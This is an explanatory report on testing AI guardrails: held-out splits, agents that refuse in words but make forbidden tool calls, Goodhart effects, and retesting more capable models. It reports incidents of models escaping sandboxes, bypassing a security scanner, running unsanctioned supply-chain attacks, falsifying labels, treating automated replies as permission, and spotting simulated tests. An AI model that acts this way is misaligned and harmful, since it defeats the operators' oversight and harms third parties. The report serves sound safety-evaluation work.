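Several well-known chat filters missed most of the unsafe records. Two versions of ShieldGemma caught about 3% of them, Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B caught 7%, Qwen3-Guard 11% and LlamaGuard4-12B 16%. LlamaGuard3-8B raised no false alarms, but its accuracy was 53%, barely higher than if it had labelled every record safe. PolyGuard caught 88% of the unsafe records, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 100 of the 250 safe ones. ShieldAgent caught 58% with few false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general model with no special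 training as a filter, caught 98%.

This is likely because developers trained many of these filters on single prompts or short chats, where the job is to judge the latest message. An agent can do damage halfway through a task and end with a harmless summary. The test is in a sense unfair because it uses the filters for a job they weren't built for, but a company that reuses a chat filter for an agent does the same.

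The laboratory also trained its own filters on agent records, and the best reached 92.8% accuracy on a test set whose tools were drawn from a pool of 2,292, none of which had appeared in training. This tests the filter on new tools, but it is a weaker test of other changes because the same software pipeline and list of risks produced both the training and test records. On ASSE-Safety, a benchmark from other researchers, the same filter scored 80.4%. The new source could explain the drop, but GPT-5.2 also fell, from 90.0% to 77.4%, so ASSE-Safety may be harder or may draw the line between safe and unsafe differently.

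### Why whole groups make a harder test

Developers commonly make a held-out test by shuffling their cases and setting some aside. Each test case then closely resembles some of the training cases. Setting aside whole groups, such as every case about one kind of harm, avoids this.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared random splits with held-out harm categories as ways to test safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models seems least likely to answer it harmfully. Their router estimated from the text of a request how likely each of 44 models was to respond harmfully. They scored its estimates by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The router scored 0.856 with a random split and 0.651 with whole categories of harm held out.

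The two figures differ because a router trained on some copyright requests can learn that a certain model handles copyright badly and apply this to the copyright requests in the test. This doesn't help with categories missing from the training set. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that relying on such patterns is legitimate if the system will receive only those same categories of request in use. The first figure therefore supports claims about familiar kinds of request, and the second supports claims about unfamiliar ones.

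Holding out groups also shows how much safety a buyer can lose by picking the "safest" model from old test results. Bhatti and Vaddina compared the model that did best on the training cases with the model that did best on the test cases. With random splits, the first model produced 3 to 30 more harmful responses per 1,000 requests than the second, depending on how many models they could choose from. When they held out categories instead, the difference was 45 to 113.

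This result is less general than one might infer from the AUROC figures. Only three of seven collections of safety tests showed a clear difference by the criterion the researchers had fixed in advance. In three of the other four, some models had produced no harmful responses, which left little room for a difference. A single category can also account for much of the difference. In the main collection, leaving out the copyright requests cut the difference for a choice between two models from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1. Testers who hold out groups should therefore report a score for each group, because the average may depend on one unusual group.

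### Refusing in words while acting through tools

All the tests so far assess text, but agents also act, and developers have mostly trained and tested refusal on what models write. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. They ran every scenario under three system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools freely. The experiment produced 17,420 data points, including 3,887 from legitimate requests that served as controls.

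They scored each run on four measures:

- **TC-safe:** the model attempted no forbidden tool call.
- **T-safe:** the model's final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the tools.
- **GAP:** the run was T-safe but not TC-safe, so the model refused in words and attempted the forbidden action anyway.
- **LEAK:** the model attempted a forbidden call, and planted personal data appeared in its reply.

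GAP shows how far to trust a model's refusals, while TC-safe measures whether the model acted safely. A GAP of 0% doesn't mean that a model is safe, because GAP counts only runs with a refusal. A model that never refused and carried out every harmful request would score zero. In a milder case from the results, DeepSeek V3.2 had a GAP of only 1% when the system prompt encouraged tool use, lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 4%, but it attempted a forbidden call in half of its runs, compared with about a quarter for Claude.

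| Model | TC-safe, neutral prompt | TC-safe, safety-reinforced | TC-safe, tool-encouraging | GAP, tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 8% |

The wording of the system prompt changed TC-safe by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. A company that edits its system prompt after testing may therefore be running an agent that behaves very differently from the one it tested. Safety instructions helped every model, but 219 cases of GAP remained with those instructions in place, about 5% of the harmful runs. In 167 of these, the model made a single forbidden call. Nearly half the cases came from the legal domain, where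 models reliably wrote refusals to requests involving confidentiality but made the call anyway.

A model can refuse a request in text and still attempt a forbidden tool call. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. Claude did this in 7% of the runs where it refused in text.

Two features of the scoring qualify these results. First, Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text by the final reply, after all the tool calls had finished, so in some GAP cases the model may have fetched private records, seen what they were and declined to pass them on. That is better than a leak, but if the call had sent a payment or deleted a file, the harm would already have been done. Second, a model that calls no tools is automatically TC-safe. Under the neutral prompt, Claude called no tools in 74% of runs. In the runs where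 models did call a tool, all six were TC-safe only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's score improved under the tool-encouraging prompt because it called fewer tools, for reasons that remain unexplained. Testers should always report how often a model completes legitimate tool tasks alongside its safety score.

A rule that blocks forbidden calls does not depend on the model refusing. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on such rules under the neutral prompt, LEAK fell by between 6 and 31 points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about ten points. In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulation in its written reasoning, but argued that it could use the tools anyway because their access controls would stop anything improper. It tried to read four production passwords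 and keys. The rules blocked these calls, but they would have gone through in the unmonitored condition. Testers need to test each safeguard with the others switched off to know whether it works alone.

### The same request with and without tools

GAP compares words and actions within one run. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked a different question: if a model refuses a request in chat, will it act on the same request when it has tools? They wrote 2,304 prompts in four domains, in matched sets of three. One version was plain chat, another offered tools, and the last offered tools and put more pressure on the model. Their main measure is

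divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Only refused requests count, so a model can't improve its score by refusing less often. Across five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), divergence ranged from 10% to 52% with ordinary tool prompts. Under pressure, it reached 66% for Qwen3-14B.

Refusal rates in chat were a poor predictor of how models behaved with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B both refused about three-quarters of harmful requests in chat, but with ordinary tool prompts, divergence was 52% for Qwen and 23% for Llama. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, 10%, partly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

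The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tool access, because the wording changes too: the chat prompts don't mention tools, and the tool prompts name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole effect to the tools. For a company, the combined effect may be the relevant one, since people do word requests differently when instructing an agent. But a tester who wants to find the cause should keep the wording identical and change only whether the tools are available.

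Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly each model was inclined to refuse, using the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. In the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, it eliminated 90%, mostly because the model stopped calling the tool rather than calling it safely. A weaker inclination to refuse therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not the larger part in most of these models.

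A test of an agent has to score both what it writes and what it does, because tool calls alone can make a harmful model look cautious. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests. Mistral-7B used the tool on just 7.8% of the requests, but it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67% of its responses overall were harmful.

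### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. There are two ways in which length can raise the number of failures, and only one of them is a weakening. If a system fails with probability q at each turn, and the turns are independent, then the chance of at least one failure in n turns is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the chance of failure on each turn, q, stays at 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 10 turns and 18% over 200. The longer conversation is riskier only because it gives the system more opportunities to fail. The system has weakened if q itself rises as the conversation goes on.

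The evidence on filters is mixed and doesn't isolate length. *AgentDoG* tests them on the set of agent records that averages nine turns and on R-Judge, an older set that averages 5.3. LlamaGuard3-8B caught 46% of unsafe cases in the shorter records but 7% in the longer ones, and ShieldAgent's rate fell from 99% to 58%. But PolyGuard caught 88% in both sets, and Qwen3-Guard did slightly better on the longer records, though it did badly on both. The two sets also differ in their tools and in how they were built. Even the longer records are short compared with a conversation that continues for weeks.

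The other studies offer even less evidence about long runs. Young used single messages, and Gupta and colleagues scored one response to each prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira let a run continue for up to ten turns but didn't compare short runs with long ones. A good score in any of these studies is therefore no evidence of how a system would behave at the hundredth turn.

To measure weakening over a long conversation, a tester can place the same request at the start, after 20 turns of ordinary work and after 100, then score only the response to that request. If the failure rate climbs with depth, q is rising. The ordinary work should be harmless and realistic so that the test doesn't change the topic as well as the length. The tester should also check how much text the filter can take in. *AgentDoG* had to evaluate ShieldGemma by a different method because the records exceeded its input limit.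 In a product, somebody has to decide how to handle the text that doesn't fit.

### When safety training does carry over

A guardrail can still work on cases unlike its training examples. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. The training contained no tool calls, but three models then used the web tool on far fewer harmful requests. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

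The other four models gave no clean result. Two also stopped using the tool on harmless requests, one began to produce garbled calls, and one lost about a fifth of its harmless calls. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed, and their tool could only read web pages. In their main experiment, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. Refusing in words and declining to act seem to be partly connected, more strongly in some models than in others. A developer who trains a model to refuse in text may also get some safer actions without training for them, but can't assume this will happen in a given model.

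Kumar and colleagues found that the order of training examples matters. They used DPO to retrain three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training had been removed. Instead of presenting examples in random order, as is standard, they started with the easy ones. An example counts as easy if the model's own answer before retraining is already more like the safe response than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, with harder examples added gradually within each.

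Categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. In those categories, the new order cut the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5%, while in the well-represented categories the rate fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so harmful responses were still about 1.7 times as common in the rare categories. Even the rare categories appeared in the training data, and the tests involved no tools.

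The new order improved accuracy by only one to three points on held-out pairs from the same source as the study's training data, but it cut the average rate of harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9% on prompts from three outside benchmarks. A tester who used only the held-out pairs would have thought the two methods nearly equal.

### How to choose the held-out sets

If the company with the coding agent wants to add a filter that checks the agent's instructions and tool calls, the tester should set aside test cases before anyone tunes the filter. These should cover each kind of change that the filter is claimed to handle. If the company waits until the filter is finished, the developers will have seen most of the available cases, and it will be hard to prove that any set of them wasn't used in tuning.

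| Kind of change | What to set aside | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Every case in one or more categories of harm | Tune on cases of deleted files, and test on exposed passwords |
| Source | Cases by people who have not seen the tuning data, with none from published collections | Tune on engineers' tasks, and test on customers' bug reports |
| Format | The same requests in layouts that the tuning data lacks | Test a typed instruction again as a support ticket and as a table |
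| Language | Translations of existing cases, and cases that fluent speakers wrote from scratch | Test in the languages of the company's other offices |
| Tool access | Matched pairs, identical except for whether tools are available | Score the reply and the attempted calls in both versions |
| Length | The same requests at several depths in a conversation | Place each one at the start, after 20 turns and after 100 |

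The language row lists two test sets, one translated and one written from scratch in the target language. Translation keeps the content fixed, so any drop in performance is due to the language. The cases written from scratch show what people ask for in that language. Young tested only in English, as did Nawal and colleagues, so their figures don't show how guardrails perform in other languages.

The tester should begin by changing one thing at a time, so that the cause of any drop is obvious. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since even two settings for each of the six rows give 64 combinations. But a few combinations will be common in real use, such as a long session with tools in a second language. The tester should build separate test sets for these, because changes that are harmless separately may cause failures when combined.

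Every test set needs both harmless and harmful cases, in similar proportions across sets. Otherwise a filter that blocks nearly everything will seem to generalise well. The number of cases also limits how precisely a failure rate can be measured. With 200 harmful cases, a measured failure rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and a run with no failures is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

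Testers should confirm that a held-out set differs from the training data. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their training prompts from the prompts in each outside benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.964 to 0.998, compared with 0.503 when they gave it two samples of the training data. A value near 0.5 suggests that the held-out cases may be too similar to the training data. A high value is weaker evidence of a meaningful difference, because the classifier may have relied on punctuation or length, so it helps to read some cases from both sets to see what differs. It also helps to search for near-copies of the training data, since one contaminated source can make a set unreliable.

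The results should appear set by set, with the worst one in plain view. An average would bury it, as it did for Qwen3Guard.

A held-out set becomes tuning data once the developers have read the filter's failures on it and adjusted the filter. This also happens, more slowly, when the company compares five filters on one set and buys the winner, because the winner's score will be partly luck. The tester should therefore keep a second set of each kind that isn't used to choose the filter, and use it once, on the filter that the company intends to deploy.

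## Repeat the tests when the model becomes more capable

Held-out cases show whether a guardrail works on new inputs, but only with the current model. A stronger model can defeat the same guardrail on the same inputs, because the old model's limited abilities may have helped hold it back. For example, a sandbox with a gap will contain any model that doesn't find the gap, and tests with those models will produce the same results as tests of a sandbox without one.

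Persistence can matter as much as skill, because risk adds up over repeated attempts, as it does over the turns of a long conversation. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping a sandbox per attempt, one that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of escaping, compared with 1% for one that stops after the first. The real difference is probably larger, because a persistent model can learn from its failures.

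### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not captured in a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company then allowed limited internal use under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

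In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for finding the quickest way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program. But the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. Earlier models had failed to find a weakness and given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and they built on it.

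The sandbox presumably had this weakness when the earlier models ran. If so, their clean records reflected how soon they gave up and were weak evidence of the sandbox's security.

In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model bypassed it, openly saying so in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step in a case like this can look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that approves or blocks single actions may miss the outcome they lead to.

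OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new adversarial tests based on the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and trained the model to do this better. It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

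This is some evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI also says that improving on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in production, a link few safety tests can show. But the post gives no counts, and the company graded its own misses. A replay also may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

The grading of the misses seems too generous. In one, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. A grader who wants to learn about the next model should score what such an action would have done if it had worked, since the next model may be more likely to succeed.

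### The variants of Goodhart's law

With the earlier models, a block by the sandbox was a reliable sign that the model would stop. Goodhart's law describes how such signs fail under optimization pressure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, credits David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with separating four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal.

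Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get players who are worse than it would expect from their height. The remedy is to expect less than the score indicates. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to deal with.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good. If a developer trains a model to give longer answers, the model may pad them without making them better.

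Adversarial Goodhart is the deliberate gaming of a measure, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains. A company seeking a good rating could do this, and so could the model under test.

Extremal Goodhart is the variant that matters most when models improve. The measure tracks the goal within some range, but optimisation pushes the system outside that range, where the relationship is different. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A tester who has seen models make up to five attempts at a barrier can infer something about a model that makes three, but has no data on one that makes 500. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp. More data on weak models doesn't help, because it all comes from inside the old range.

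A simple equation shows how a measure can be useful in the middle of its range and misleading at the top. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent, average zero, and follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. Then the best estimate of G is half of M. A score of 4 suggests a true value of 2, and a score of 8 suggests 4, so a higher score is still better news. But if very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than very large values of G, the paper shows that M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Imagine that most models earn between 40 and 80 on a test by doing the work, while a few mediocre ones find the answer key and score 100. A buyer who picks the top scorer will get one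 of the mediocre models.

OpenAI's sandbox incident looks mainly extremal, because the model was more persistent than any the company had based its expectations on. The scanner incident is closer to adversarial, because the model was working against the check itself. The difference affects what a tester should do, because longer test runs would probably have revealed the persistence, but a model that works against checks may look for a way around each new one.

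### Over-optimisation

Researchers had seen sudden changes of this kind in much simpler systems. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four reinforcement learning environments whose rewards left out part of what the designers wanted. They then varied the agents' capability by changing model size, training length, the precision of actions and the noise in observations. The more capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In some cases, once capability passed a certain level, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply. A forecast based on agents below that level would have missed the fall, so the researchers suggested also monitoring for anomalous behaviour.

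Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), measured a more gradual decline. Developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then optimise the main model to score well on it. A simple way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which the main model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. For this method, the true reward follows the formula

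R = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1, 1.6 at d = 2 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero by d = 10, where the optimised model is no better than the one the developers started with. A developer who checked only as far as d = 3 would have seen an improvement every time. The gains shrink from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, but developers would have to measure the true reward to see this, and they use a reward model because the true reward is expensive to measure.

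Later work has changed the formula but found the same general problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model, and found that R = d(a − b log d) fits well. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capability does not make every kind of over-optimisation worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data. Performance grows roughly with the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller. M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the permitted KL divergence. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million would raise the maximum performance by only about 22%.

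A tester should not use these curves to predict when a safety measure will fail. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose. Once a model can do that, the smooth curve may no longer apply.

### The same test on a stronger model

The direct way to find out whether a result holds for a more capable model is to repeat the test on that model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with three OpenAI models and published the results on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra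 completed such an attack on targets outside its task's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and zero for GPT-5.5.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each run simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools' responses, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. The rates therefore do not estimate what happens in ordinary use.

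The scenario was broadly realistic. AISI had based it on recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cyber evaluation and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. AISI had also had its own incident, in which agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions.

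A completed attack requires both a disposition and a capability:

P(completes attack) = P(attempts it) × P(succeeds, given an attempt)

The zero for GPT-5.5 could mean that the model never attempted an attack, or that every attempt failed. If every attempt failed, the result gives no reassurance about a more skilful successor. Testers should therefore report attempts and partial steps as well as completed attacks. In this test, the partial steps included creating fake identities and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

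Astra was more careful than its predecessors in one respect. It often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering "no" might have stopped it, but the test didn't include anyone to reply.

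The wording of the instructions made an even larger difference than the choice of model. The system card reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%), a thirtyfold drop, compared with a nearly fivefold difference between Astra and Sol. It is unclear why the system card's 12% is so much lower than the 29.2% in AISI's post, published 25 days later, so comparing figures only within each publication is safer.

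AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

The stronger model, Astra, did better than Sol on other tests in the system card. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, although it flagged Astra more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100, but warned that Astra recognised its tests too often for low rates to be strong evidence of safe behaviour. Because a more capable model can do better on some tests and worse on others,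 a company that repeats only one of its old tests may wrongly conclude that the new model is safer, or that it is less safe.

### Tests that run out of range

Repeating a test is useful only while its scores can still show differences between models. A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement. OpenAI has retired two of its tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models saturated them. On one of its newer tests, resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%, so the test can barely measure any improvement in the next model.

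A saturated safety test is still useful for catching a model that has got worse, so it makes sense to keep running it. A saturated test of dangerous capability is less useful, because it was meant to support the claim that a model cannot do something, and it can't support that claim once models pass it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers may base one on the claim that a system lacks a dangerous skill. In November 2024 AISI published a template for these "inability" arguments, which try to show that a system lacks the skills for offensive hacking. Such an argument can be sound when written but soon become wrong. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

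Harder tests may not last long either. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

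The results are weaker than the counts suggest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, so the test was easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about. The network also had no security staff to respond to attacks, and one Windows protection was off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre not to read the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But the results are enough to defeat an inability argument based on Sol's failure at the test.

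A test's tasks can also be too short to measure a more capable model. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, says its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. If a company lets an agent work for a week, a test made up of one-day tasks leaves most of that week unexamined.

A test suite with several levels of difficulty stays useful for longer as models improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compares Astra with Sol on three suites. The results for two of them were as follows:

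| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

In the remaining suite of short, well-defined challenges, Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, so that suite is close to saturation. Scores on the Elite level are still zero, which leaves the full range for measuring improvement but doesn't show how close a model came. Scoring partial progress would help. The difficulty labels are also only a rough guide, since Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

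### Weak elicitation and a margin for it

A model can also look weak because testers didn't bring out its full ability. Their efforts to do so, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or more time, are called elicitation. In an early example, GPT-4 Turbo's performance on buffer overflows jumped once researchers gave it better supporting software. For agents that work for many hours, the limit on computing power for each run has become just as important. AISI reports that raising this limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the leading models appear to improve.

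Zero Energy shows how large the effect can be. According to Help Net Security, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, lasted more than 15 hours and consumed 73.1 million tokens. AISI had earlier limited its expert-level hacking tasks to 50 million tokens per run. That limit would have cut off at least half of the 12 successful runs, and a report might have described the model as solving the network half the time or less. Even without such a limit, AISI says its results are a minimum. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

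Testers can respond by leaving a margin. Let s be the measured score, e the most that better elicitation might add, g the growth expected before the next test, and T the score at which the model would need stronger safeguards. The company should then act when

s + e + g ≥ T

Suppose that the threshold T is 50%, that better elicitation might add 15 points (e), and that the company expects growth of 10 points (g). The company should then strengthen its safeguards at a measured score of 25%, even though the model appears only halfway to the threshold. Choosing e and g is hard. Between Sol and Astra, the score on Irregular's Easy challenges rose by 49 points, so a growth allowance of 10 would have been far too small. If capability can jump as it did in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, no allowance based on past growth is certain to be enough.

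Testing early reduces g, because less can change between one test and the next. A test just before public release would have been too late for OpenAI's long-running model, which misbehaved during internal use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted use.

OpenAI also left something like a margin with Astra. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before outside testing began, OpenAI decided that Astra might reach this level, tightened its security controls, and paused internal work that did not yet meet them. It later concluded that Astra did reach the level. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, the model would have stayed under the weaker controls until then.

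The drawback of a margin is false alarms. Some models that "might" be dangerous will turn out not to be, and the company will have delayed useful work unnecessarily. But the company can make up for a delay later, so a wide margin makes most sense for capabilities that could cause irreversible harm, such as a leaked model or a real attack. A wide margin is hardly worth the trouble for minor problems, such as an assistant occasionally giving a rude answer.

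### Retesting the coding agent

If the company with the coding agent replaces the model inside build 4.1 with a stronger one, the old result lapses under the claim sheet. Before repeating the 600 tasks, the tester should find out why the old agent stayed in its folder, because the tasks may need to change too.

| Why the old agent may have stayed in its folder | What the old logs would show | How to test the new agent |
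|---|---|---|
| It had no reason to leave | Tasks in which it never met a barrier | Add tasks that are easier to finish by leaving the folder |
| It gave up when blocked | One error, then a message to the user | Count how often it tries again after a block |
| It tried to leave and failed | Several attempts at the same barrier | Repair the weak points and count attempts as well as escapes |
| It ran out of time | Runs that ended at the two-hour limit | Run some tasks with a much higher limit |
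| The barrier is sound | Nothing that would prove it | Have a security specialist or a capable model try to get out |

Only the check in the last row tests the barrier separately from the agent's habits. AISI built a benchmark for this purpose, SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. The tester should run escape attempts in an isolated copy with nothing valuable inside. A pass shows only that the barrier held against that attacker, so this test also needs repeating when better attackers become available.

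A longer time limit, automatic retries or better supporting software can make an existing model more capable, so the tester should repeat the tests after such changes without waiting for a new model.

Counting escape attempts gives an earlier warning than counting successful escapes. If the new agent makes 60 attempts to leave its folder across the 600 tasks, and each has a 1% chance of success, there is a 55% chance that none succeeds. In that case, the agent would get a perfect score on a test that recorded only escapes.

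## Repeat the tests after further training or a repair

A model can behave differently from the version that passed the tests even if it is no more capable. Developers keep training their models to add skills or correct faults, often by fine-tuning them on a fairly small set of examples, and this can change behaviour unintentionally. In experiments described in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was acceptable in the setting it came from, so a developer checking them one at a time would have found nothing to remove. But fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on gender equality from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. The models had applied behaviour that was appropriate in its original context to one where it wasn't.

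Repairs carry an extra risk because the developer usually knows which test exposed the fault and repeats that test to check the repair. The model can then pass even if the repair changed its behaviour almost nowhere else.

### Blocking one bad option at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that some repairs will keep failing. In its example, an AI has the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. Once it is capable enough to consider giving people heroin, it plans to do that, so its programmers add a penalty for administering heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers penalise every prohibited drug, and the AI starts planning research on a new drug. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes able to consider an option that the patch doesn't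 cover.

In symbols, each patch changes what the AI maximises:

U_(i+1) = U_i + P_i

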